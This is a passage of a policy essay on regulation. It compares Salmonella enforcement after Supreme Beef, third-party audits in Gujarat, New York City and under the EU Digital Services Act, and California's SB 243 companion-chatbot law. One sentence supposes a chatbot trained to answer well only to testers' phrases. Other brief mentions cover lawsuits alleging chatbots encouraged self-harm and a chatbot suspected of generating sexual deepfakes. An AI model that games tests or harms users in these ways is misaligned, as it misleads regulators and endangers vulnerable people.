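In *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2001), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the penalty for failing the Salmonella tests. Supreme Beef, a Texas beef-grinding company, adopted a HACCP plan in June 1998, and FSIS began testing its meat that November. The standard allowed Salmonella in 7.5% of ground beef samples, and FSIS found it in 47% of Supreme Beef's.

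The company made changes, and the figure in the second set of tests was 20.8%. Supreme Beef objected that its own tests of parallel samples had found only 7.5%, but FSIS rejected the appeal. By autumn 1999 the company was about to fail for a third time. It promised to meet the standard within 180 days but did not explain how, and FSIS decided to withdraw its inspectors. Supreme Beef sued on the day they were due to leave, and a district court blocked the withdrawal.

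The meat inspection law lets USDA refuse to pass meat prepared in insanitary conditions that may have "rendered" it injurious to health. The case depended on the word "rendered", which the appeals court held covers only harmful changes that happen inside the plant. Supreme Beef had argued throughout that the Salmonella was already in the beef trimmings it bought, and USDA did not dispute this. Since FSIS tested only the finished meat, a failed test couldn't show that the plant had made the meat worse.

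USDA replied that grinding spreads Salmonella from infected meat to clean meat. The court rejected this argument because the law does not treat Salmonella in raw meat as harmful in itself. Ordinary cooking kills it, and the court quoted a 1974 decision: "American housewives and cooks normally are not ignorant or stupid." The company won, but it had gone bankrupt in 2000 and was in liquidation by the time of the ruling.

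CIDRAP's *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001) reported that the ruling left USDA without authority to shut plants for exceeding the Salmonella standard. Frontline's *Supreme Beef v. USDA* says that some people saw the ruling as a serious blow to the inspection reforms. FSIS kept testing, but a plant's failure was no longer enough to close it and instead became a reason to examine its plan and hygiene more closely.

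In terms of Coglianese and Lazer's model, the standard had raised *P2*, the expected penalty for writing a plan and doing nothing with it. FSIS could act on contaminated meat without having to catch the plant skipping a step. After the ruling, it again had to prove that something was wrong inside the plant, which is much harder.

### Salmonella policy up to 2026

FSIS now relies partly on publicity. It assigns each poultry plant to a category based on its Salmonella results and publishes the category, as it did again in June (FSIS, *Constituent Update*, June 5, 2026). The categories may matter to supermarkets and restaurant chains, which can buy elsewhere, but few shoppers know which plant their chicken came from.

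In 2024, FSIS tried to bring back enforceable product standards by declaring certain contaminated products adulterated, which would make them illegal to sell. It started with breaded stuffed chicken, which can look cooked when it is raw. FSIS's *Salmonella Not Ready-To-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products* (2024) treats this chicken as adulterated if it contains at least one colony-forming unit (roughly one live bacterium) of Salmonella per gram.

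FSIS has since put off enforcing this limit. FSIS's *Delayed Verification Sampling of Not Ready-to-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products* explains that the available tests produce false positives, especially when there are few bacteria. Consumer Reports' *USDA Letter on NRTE Breaded Stuffed Chicken* (2026) asks for the validation data for the test kit, which FSIS had called accurate when it set the limit. Whether or not the kit is accurate, the limit has no effect until FSIS has a test it is willing to use.

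A broader proposal in August 2024 would have applied the same approach to raw chicken and some turkey products. It considered both the amount of Salmonella in the meat, with a threshold of 10 colony-forming units per gram, and how dangerous the strain was. FSIS's *Salmonella Framework for Raw Poultry Products* (2025) withdrew the proposal in April 2025 after 7,089 comments, most from organised letter-writing campaigns. More than twenty years after the Supreme Beef decision, FSIS's legal authority to set such standards was among the most contested issues.

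The current approach is voluntary. In June 2026, FSIS invited poultry plants to join a pilot by measuring Salmonella at several stages of processing or by adding a validated control point to their plans. To validate a control point, a plant needs scientific evidence that the treatment works and must show that it works in that plant, according to FSIS's *Constituent Update* for July 10, 2026. In return, plants can ask to do less routine testing. FSIS may also judge them on as little as 13 weeks of results instead of 52, according to Food Safety Magazine, so a plant's old results stop counting against it sooner once it improves.

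The pilot should at least produce better data. A test that only detects whether Salmonella is present can't distinguish a lightly contaminated chicken from a heavily contaminated one, and ProFood World's *FSIS Shifts Salmonella Testing Toward Quantification* reports that the agency wants to measure the amount and focus on the most dangerous strains. Measuring at each stage could also show how much Salmonella arrived with the birds, the kind of information that was missing in Supreme Beef. But the food safety lawyer Bill Marler, in *USDA/FSIS Would Rather Measure Salmonella Than Call It What It Is*, objects that the pilot "measures" but "does not decide," since a plant can join, find a lot of Salmonella and still sell its chicken.

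Policy on Listeria, another dangerous bacterium, has been firmer. People eat deli meat without cooking it, so the law treats Listeria in it as adulteration. After a deadly 2024 outbreak traced to Boar's Head, USDA changed how it oversees Listeria in ready-to-eat food. In October 2026 it announced more testing at deli counters (Beach 2026, *USDA to expand testing at deli counters*).

### Product tests for companion chatbots

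Experience with food safety rules favours pairing a plan with a numerical standard that the company doesn't set. The juice rule included such a standard and seems to have prevented illness. The meat rule also included one, and Salmonella fell, though nobody knows how much of the decline the rule caused. Seafood processors had mainly plans and an annual inspection, and the prospect of inspection did little to improve the plans.

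The Supreme Beef case suggests how to write a law that requires both a crisis protocol and tests of the chatbot's replies. Many companion apps run on another company's language model, and an operator whose chatbot fails the test could blame the model, much as Supreme Beef blamed its trimmings. A legislature can rule out this defense by making the operator responsible for the chatbot's replies whatever their source. It should also state that failing the test is itself a violation, so that the regulator doesn't have to infer a bad protocol from bad replies.

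Chatbots are easier to test than meat in some ways. A laboratory needs time to grow bacteria, and meat spoils while the plant waits. An operator can run thousands of test conversations before releasing a new model and loses little by waiting for the results. Repeating the tests after every update would also be fairly cheap.

The comparison is weaker for what a test measures. An inspector who takes a package of ground beef has a sample of what customers will eat, but someone who tests a chatbot has to make up the user's side of the conversation. Laboratories can also agree on how to count bacteria, whereas two psychologists may disagree about whether a reply was helpful. A meat plant can't remove Salmonella only from the packages that inspectors will pick, but an operator could train its chatbot to respond well to the phrases that testers use and badly to everything else.

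The method also depends on having a point at which to control the hazard. The operator of an AI companion has such a point when a user says she wants to die. With emotional dependence, there is no single message to catch, so the operator might have to change the whole product. Contamination in raw oysters poses a similar problem, because the seller can control it by cooking the oysters but can then no longer sell them raw.

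## Required audits of factories, hiring software and online platforms

The FDA could visit each seafood processor only about once a year, and a state that regulates chatbots may well have fewer inspectors than the FDA. Many laws address the shortage by requiring the company to hire an independent auditor. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports problems risks losing a client.

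It is usually hard to tell how much this conflict of interest distorts audits, because nobody knows what an honest report would have contained. Economists found out in the Indian state of Gujarat by having other engineers measure the same factories again.

### Factory audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to get an environmental audit every year. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe how the system worked before they changed it. A plant hired a private audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney. The firm then sent its report to the plant and the state pollution regulator.

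The High Court, which created the scheme, had anticipated some cheating. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors that filed false reports could lose their certificates. These safeguards did little. Auditors and plants said before the experiment that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the samples. The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

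The economists and the regulator tried a different system at about half of the 473 plants in the study, which they chose at random. It had four new features:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
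3. **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Duflo and her colleagues expected these features to work better together than separately. Auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants could choose them, even with back-checks. And if nobody repeated the readings, a randomly assigned auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a bribe.

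### False reports and pollution

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. The clearest evidence of cheating was in the readings for airborne particles, which have a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants were above the limit, but the back-checks found that 59% were. Auditors put 73% of the plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, while the back-checks found only 19% in that range. This suggests that some auditors made up readings that would pass without standing out.

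Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so better firms joining the experiment can't explain the improvement.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The drop in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, as was the increase in the share of readings within the legal limits. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

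The size of the average effect is less certain than its direction. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and her colleagues argue that these readings were real, because the same plants had long records of violations.

The researchers also can't say how much each feature contributed, because they introduced most of them together. Reported pollution jumped in the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. This suggests that the pay had its own effect, but it began at every plant in the new system at the same time. Two years is also a short time for auditors and plants to learn how to get round new rules.

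Honest reports mattered because the regulator was willing to punish. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity at about 10% of the plants. In the terms of Coglianese and Lazer's model, better audits raised the chance of getting caught but did not change the penalty. The same audits might have achieved little under a regulator that never acted on them.

The experiment also depended on a measurement that two engineers could repeat and compare. Audits of software often have nothing as firm.

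### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* lets an employer use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. It was one of the first laws in the world to require an independent audit of algorithms for bias, according to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*.

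The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. Suppose a tool advances 100 of 200 male applicants and 70 of 200 female applicants. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, so the impact ratio for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.7. The auditor also calculates the ratio for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

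US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no passing mark. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with the audit requirement and can keep using the tool, although it may face a discrimination lawsuit.

The impact ratio can also fail to reflect large differences between groups. Where a tool gives scores, the audit compares how often each group scores above the median. If recruiters interview only the top 20 of 1,000 applicants, nearly all 20 could be men even though men and women are equally likely to score above the median. The impact ratio would still be close to 1.

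Auditors have to settle some basic questions themselves. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules don't specify whether to audit the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, or what evidence to collect. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, a study of audits conducted under the law, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list the reliability of the data among the main difficulties. Both work for Eticas, which sells software for these audits. Two competent, honest auditors could therefore reach different figures for the same employer.

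The law bars auditors who helped build or use the tool, or who have a financial stake in the employer or the software vendor. But the employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor, and nobody routinely repeats the calculation. The system resembles Gujarat's old one in these respects.

### How employers decide whether they are covered

Local Law 144 applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override a human conclusion. An employer that ranks applicants by software score but also has a recruiter read each CV might decide that the law doesn't apply because the score is one factor among several, and it doesn't have to report that decision to anyone.

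In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues examined the effect of this discretion. They had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices from 13.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some presumably used no such software, and others may have concluded that the law didn't cover theirs. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer was required to have one.

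Nearly all the published audits showed impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but the published audits are probably a favorable sample, because an employer with a poor result could stop using the tool or decide that the law had never applied to it.

New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli audited New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its law on hiring software, in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, and the Comptroller's team found 17 that the department had missed, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The team concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports.

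One problem was the agency's reliance on complaints. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, list inconsistent handling of complaints and limited proactive enforcement among the findings. Complaints are a poor way to find undisclosed hiring software because rejected applicants rarely know whether a person or a program made the decision. An employer that says nothing about its tool is less likely to attract a complaint than one that publishes a bad audit.

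The fines are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so the fines could add up, but only for an employer that gets caught. The expected penalty for skipping the audit, *P1* in Coglianese and Lazer's model, was close to zero, so many employers had no need to comply even on paper.

The agency promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. In January 2026, the law firm DLA Piper advised employers that they might face stricter enforcement. More inspections should uncover employers that are clearly required to have an audit, but the definition will still give the rest a lot of room to argue that they aren't.

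### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union leaves less to the company's discretion. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission designates the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about 10% of the population. A company can't exempt itself, though it can contest its designation. Amazon and Zalando both did so in the EU's General Court and lost, and both have appealed, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*.

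In August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, which brings an important companion product under the act. It may take time to establish how duties written for platforms and search engines apply when a user confides in a chatbot.

Article 34 of the act requires each designated company to assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year. These include the spread of illegal content, harm to minors, and serious effects on users' physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires the company to reduce the risks it finds. The two articles form a process rule with very broad aims.

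Article 37 adds a yearly independent audit at the company's expense. For each obligation, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures. The company must then report what it did about them, as *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) describes.

The act tries to keep auditors independent. They can't accept a fee that depends on the result, sell the company certain other services around the time of the audit, or audit it for more than ten years in a row. But the company still chooses its auditor. Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit, and auditors still filed false reports.

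### What the platform auditors concluded

In the first round of online platform audits, published in late 2024, auditors gave 18 of the 19 platforms a negative report, according to KPMG, an accounting firm that itself audits some of them. In the second round, 19 of 23 platforms got a negative report.

Under the Digital Services Act, failing one of the dozens of obligations is generally enough for a negative overall audit opinion. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that second-round auditors gave positive opinions on 79% of individual obligations and negative ones on 6%. The most common failure concerned notices to people who had reported illegal content. Platforms must promptly tell these people what they decided and how to challenge the decision, and 43% of the opinions on this duty were negative.

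Auditors can check that a document exists much more easily than they can judge whether the measures in it are adequate. Platforms must keep the documents behind their risk assessments, and 87% got a positive opinion for doing so. Only 30% got a positive opinion for reducing the risks, while 43% got a positive opinion with comments, 9% got a negative one, and auditors reached no conclusion about the rest.

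Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round audit reports under the Digital Services Act and found that auditors mostly checked procedures. They looked at whether the platform had documented a process for assessing risk and matched each risk to a stated remedy. For example, platforms must carry out an extra assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on risk, and the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. To identify a feature that should have been assessed, the auditors would have had to decide what counts as critical.

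Much of this caution arises because nobody has established how much harm to civic debate or mental health is acceptable on a platform with 45 million users. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (DSA Observatory, 2025) notes that some reports used benchmarks the platforms had defined themselves, and criticises auditors for their reluctance to interpret the law. Even audits of simpler duties had problems. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) found significant weaknesses in how the first-round auditors verified transparency practices, such as the data platforms publish about themselves.

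Child protection has had a firmer benchmark since the Commission published guidelines on it in July 2025. In their 2026 reports, most companies compare their practices with these guidelines, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe alternatives and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Auditors can therefore judge the substance of a company's practices, but a company willing to accept a negative opinion can carry on as before.

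### X's change of auditor

FTI had also audited X, formerly Twitter, in the first round, and was the only auditor to give any platform a negative opinion on its risk duties. It found basic gaps in X's assessment of its recommendation algorithm, content moderation and advertising. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data but couldn't produce it.

X had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people, and it counted this only as a safety measure. FTI also objected that X had not considered whether leaving the posts up created risk.

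X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties. It gave several reasons, including that the Commission was already investigating it and might reach different conclusions. For the next audit, it hired another firm, BDO, which gave no opinion on the obligations under investigation.

BDO was following guidance from an industry group that also includes Deloitte, EY and KPMG. The group advises auditors in many cases to withhold an opinion while the Commission is investigating, because the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round, auditors withheld opinions on the risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because of Commission investigations. The public therefore learns least from the audits of platforms under investigation.

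X's decision to change auditors may not be typical. Of the 19 platforms with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors by late 2025, and Pornhub kept FTI even though FTI had criticised it. But a company with a lenient auditor has no reason to look for another. Nobody repeated the European audits the way the engineers did in Gujarat, so it isn't known how many favourable opinions were wrong.

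### The Commission's fines

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Its first fine under the act, in December 2025, was €120 million against X for breaking transparency rules. It has since fined two online marketplaces, Temu and AliExpress, for failing to assess and reduce risks. Temu's fine was €200 million, and AliExpress's, in July 2026, was a record €550 million (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). AliExpress called the fine disproportionate. It had until October 20 to submit a plan for fixing the problem.

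According to Ernicke's *Digital Services Act*, AliExpress underestimated how many illegal products it was selling because it relied on a single figure that covered only part of its moderation. The company's first-round auditor had given no opinion on its duties in this area.

The European Commission's case against Temu shows how a regulator can check a company's risk assessment against what shoppers find on its platform. *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* cites a mystery shopping exercise in which buyers were very likely to come across illegal products, such as unsafe baby toys. Temu had based its assessment on general information about the industry rather than on its own marketplace. It had also published no audit report by December 2025, according to KPMG, although the Commission had designated it a very large online platform in May 2024.

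These fines make it much riskier to comply only on paper, because the Commission punished companies that had done risk assessments but done them badly. The Commission had an advantage in both cases, however, because product safety law already defines an unsafe toy. An investigator trying to show that a platform underestimated its effect on teenagers' mental health has no comparable definition.

Companies' accounts of their own risks still need checking. Scott and Jahangir report that Google's 2026 assessment added the risks that people will turn to AI when thinking about suicide and will form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X acknowledged that AI makes sexual deepfakes cheaper to produce, but treated them mostly as images made elsewhere. At the time, the Commission was investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, had generated such images.

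### Auditing a companion chatbot

If operators decide whether their own products meet a state's definition of a companion chatbot, one could conclude that its product is a general assistant and publish no audit, much as New York employers could decide that the law didn't cover their hiring software. States could avoid this by naming the products covered, as the Commission does, which is practical because there are few large operators.

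The conflict over payment will also arise wherever operators hire their own auditors, which matters for California's new audit requirement. Back-checks are possible in principle, because a second team can hold the same test conversations with the same version of the chatbot. The replies will vary between attempts, so the two teams would have to compare rates. If an auditor reports that a chatbot offered crisis help in 98 of 100 conversations and the second team finds 80 of 100, the gap is too large for chance to explain. Either the auditor's report is wrong or the two teams judged the replies differently, and the regulator can read the transcripts to find out which.

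## California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243

SB 243, California's first companion chatbot law, relies on operators to describe their own safety procedures and count their own referrals to crisis services. For most of 2025, the bill would have required independent audits, but the legislature removed that requirement a week before passing it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on October 13, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2025). New York already had a companion chatbot law, but California's was the first with specific protections for minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025).

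### Which chatbots the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that answers in an adaptive, human-like way and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over time. The definition depends on what the product can do, so a general assistant may qualify even if its maker never advertises it as a companion. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the definition slightly broader than New York's because New York's also refers to remembering past conversations and starting new ones unprompted.

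The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, internal research or technical help. It also excludes video game characters that can talk only about the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sex. Smart speakers are exempt if they neither sustain a relationship with the user nor tend to provoke an emotional response. A speaker that stores details of a user's divorce and brings up the subject the following week would presumably not be exempt.

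TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, objected that the definition still covered general-purpose models, but the broad wording stayed in the bill. TechNet asked whether a chatbot that conducts a mock job interview is meeting a "social need". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *Companion chatbots* (2025), its analysis of the July version, that a mock interview wouldn't normally count as a core social relationship. But the committee thought the bill should cover general assistants because people form intense attachments to them, and gave the example of a woman who had fallen in love with ChatGPT.

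### What operators must do

| Duty | Users | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain a crisis protocol that includes referring users to a crisis service | All | Process, with a prescribed referral |
| Publish details of the protocol | All | Prescriptive |
| Disclose that the chatbot is AI, if a reasonable person would be misled | All | Prescriptive |
| Warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | All | Prescriptive |
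| Disclose that the chatbot is AI, and remind the user of this and suggest a break every three hours | Known minors | Prescriptive |
| Take reasonable measures against certain sexual content | Known minors | Process |
| Report each year on referrals and protocols | All | Process, with prescribed contents |
| Use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation | All | Process |

None of these duties is clearly a behaviour standard. The duty on sexual content comes close, but it requires only reasonable measures. It also covers only explicit images, and messages that directly tell a minor to engage in sexual conduct. A written sexual role-play with a 14-year-old appears to fall outside it unless the chatbot tells the child to engage in such conduct.

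Under SB 243, an operator may not let its chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The operator does not need an agency to approve the protocol first, but the protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis hotline or text line if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

Starting July 1, 2027, operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must give the number of referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year, so the first reports should cover 2026. They must also describe their protocols for detecting and responding to users' suicidal thoughts, and for stopping the chatbot from discussing suicide with users. The office will post data from the reports on its website.

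Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The act doesn't assign enforcement to any state agency. TechNet wanted the attorney general to be the only enforcer, because private suits could punish an operator for a glitch that dropped a single three-hour reminder. The right to sue stayed in the bill through every later round of amendments.

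### What the bill lost

State Senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025. CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), which collects every version, shows that the first draft required audits but included neither a crisis protocol nor a provision for private suits. It also would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in minors, how many times those minors attempted suicide or died by it, and how often a chatbot brought up the subject.

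In March, Padilla added the crisis protocol and dropped the counts of attempts and deaths, which were the bill's only measures of what happened to users. The counts would probably have been poor measures, because an operator seldom learns that a user has died unless the family sues or a newspaper reports it, and an operator that made no effort to find out would have reported the fewest deaths.

By July the bill covered adults as well as children. Operators would have had to get regular independent audits and publish a summary of the results. They would also have had to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often a chatbot brought up suicide. The bill would have required them to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from encouraging more use or rewarding users at unpredictable intervals. The committee's example was an unsolicited "I miss you" message to someone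 who had stopped chatting.

The amendments of September 4 removed the audits, the count of how often chatbots raised suicide, and the duty concerning engagement. They replaced the count of detected suicidal thoughts with a count of referrals and delayed all reporting until July 2027. They also removed the three-hour reminders for adults and added exemptions for games and smart speakers. The final Senate analysis, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025), says the amendments "significantly narrow" the bill.

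The same amendments added the provisions on sexual content and evidence-based methods. They also extended the protocol, which had covered only what the user said, to what the chatbot produces. This was an improvement because some of the lawsuits that prompted the bill alleged that chatbots had encouraged self-harm.

Losing the engagement duty mattered most for emotional dependence, because that provision conflicted most directly with operators' commercial interests. The duty was also legally vulnerable. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that a blanket restriction on encouraging engagement would have to survive strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a limit on speech, and doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify restricting adults. This argument did not apply to the audits, which trade groups said would add significant costs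 without much benefit to users. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had answered in July that audits would ensure companies "aren't grading their own homework."

### The case for the cuts, and the groups that left

Padilla defended the weaker bill as the one that could become law. In *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, Lima-Strong (2025) quotes him as wanting "the strongest possible protections" but needing a bill that the legislature would pass and the governor would sign. He also wanted a law that could operate by January. Two people briefed on the talks told Lima-Strong that Newsom's office had been consulted on the amendments, and Padilla said he had worked "very collaboratively" with the office.

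Industry groups had a further reason to accept SB 243 because the legislature was also considering AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Several groups that had opposed both bills later supported SB 243 as the alternative. One of them, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, told CalMatters (2025) that the revised bill would make children safer without an overbroad ban on AI products.

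Child safety groups moved the other way. The Tech Oversight Project, Common Sense Media and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics all withdrew their support days before the final votes. Tech Oversight's letter, reproduced in an Assembly analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), gives four reasons:

- weaker protections, which for minors apply only if the operator knows the user's age
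- exemptions for games and smart speakers
- the loss of independent audits
- the delay in reporting until July 2027

The pediatricians worried that the bill could mislead parents into thinking their children were protected. They wrote that without the audits and other key protections, the bill risked becoming "an empty gesture rather than meaningful policy."

Newsom's later decisions give Padilla's defence some support. He signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, which he thought could unintentionally lead to a total ban on companion chatbots for minors. But an audit is a much milder demand than a ban, so the veto doesn't show that he would have rejected an audit requirement. Newsom also promised to build on SB 243 the following year, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Padilla may have been right about what could pass in 2025, but in 2026 California replaced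 SB 243's provisions on minors with a law that requires risk assessments and audits.

### What a useless protocol would violate

Suppose an operator's software searches messages for the word "suicide" and shows a hotline number when it finds it. If a user writes that she doesn't want to wake up tomorrow, the software misses the message and the chatbot continues its role-play. The operator still has a protocol, has published it, and will report its referrals on time.

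Whether the operator has broken the law depends on how a court reads the protocol clause. The clause may mean only that the protocol must provide for referrals, in which case the operator has probably complied. Or it may mean that the operator must refer every user who expresses suicidal thoughts, which would make it a behaviour standard with no allowance for error that no detection software could meet. A court might also take a middle position and hold that the procedure is too crude to count as a protocol "for preventing" anything.

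The September amendments may have helped such an operator slightly. Earlier versions required that it "has implemented" a protocol, while the final law requires that it "maintains" one, which may be easier to satisfy with a document alone.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to the same vagueness for the opposite reason, complaining that operators couldn't tell what protocol would be enough to avoid liability. A vague duty can favor careless companies, since careful ones pay for safeguards that the law may not require.

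The user's best argument may rest on the duty to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation. An expert could readily show that searching for one word misses many of the ways people talk about wanting to die. But the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the act doesn't define "evidence-based" or "suicidal ideation". The duty also appears in the section on annual reports, so the operator could argue that it governs only how referrals or suicidal thoughts are counted. Many state laws, not just California's, leave it unclear when and how an operator should intervene, according to PYMNTS's summary of a later article by Jordan Wrigley and Sarah Hanson.

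Even after proving a violation, the user would have to show that it injured her. If she had harmed herself, she would need to persuade a court that a referral could have made a difference. The $1,000 minimum helps people whose injuries are real but hard to value in dollars. If 2,000 users each proved that a missed referral had injured them, the operator would owe at least $2 million. A family suing over a death would seek far more than $1,000, and the act leaves the family's claims under other laws intact.

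In Coglianese and Lazer's model, the penalty for having no plan (*P1*) is fairly credible under SB 243, because anyone can see from an operator's website that the protocol is missing. The expected penalty for a plan that does nothing (*P2*) depends on an injured user finding out what went wrong, hiring a lawyer and winning on several untested questions. The audits would have made someone responsible for checking the plans before anyone was hurt.

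### Three published protocols

The protocols that operators have published differ considerably in length and detail. CHAI, which offers AI characters to adults, covers the subject in two short paragraphs of its *Safety Center*. It scans every user message for self-harm content and, when it finds any, either refuses to reply or substitutes a safer reply. It refers users to crisis services when they express "self-harm intent". That trigger looks narrower than the statute's, because a person can wish to be dead without intending to act on it, though CHAI's software may in practice respond to both the wish and the intent.

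Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), which covers its chatbot Pi, cites the California code and is dated ten days before the law took effect. Pi is supposed to acknowledge the user's distress, encourage them to seek support, and direct them to local crisis services. It should also interrupt conversations that could encourage suicide, and it may pause the chat to give the user a break. Inflection AI runs its own safety benchmarks on its models but gives no results.

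The law lets operators choose whether to impose a pause. A 2026 bill proposed making one mandatory after two credible expressions of crisis within 72 hours (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026).

Anthropic's protocol for its assistant Claude is the most detailed of the three. When automated systems detect signs of suicidal thoughts, Claude's consumer app displays a banner with crisis services for the user's region. The banner can also appear when someone asks how to help a friend or is working with fiction centered on suicide. The protocol uses the term "evidence-based" five times but doesn't name a study or a measurement scale. It has no figures on how often detection succeeds, though it links to a blog post about Anthropic's evaluations.

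These pages show some useful things, such as whether an operator would ever stop a conversation, but not which product is safest. CHAI's protocol is only two paragraphs long, yet its software could miss fewer users in crisis than software with a longer protocol. SB 243 doesn't require operators to publish the error rates that would show this, so outside testers would have to check whether the protocols work in conversation.

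The documents also do not show that the law changed the products. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in July 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had systems to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. For companies like these, the law may mostly have led them to describe publicly what they already did. It could have had more effect on smaller operators. JanitorAI, a site for AI characters, now links to an SB 243 compliance page from its content rules, but the existence of that page does not show whether its safeguards are new.

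All three companies also restrict their products to adults. This limits the effect of the law's provisions for minors, which apply only when the operator knows that a user is under 18. An operator that discovers a child on an adult service will probably close the account rather than start sending break reminders. A child it doesn't discover gets only the protections that adults get.

### What a count of referrals can mean

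If an operator reports twice as many referrals as the year before, its software may have become better at recognising users in crisis. Alternatively, more of its users may be in distress, perhaps because the product is making them worse, or the software may be showing hotline numbers to people who don't need them.

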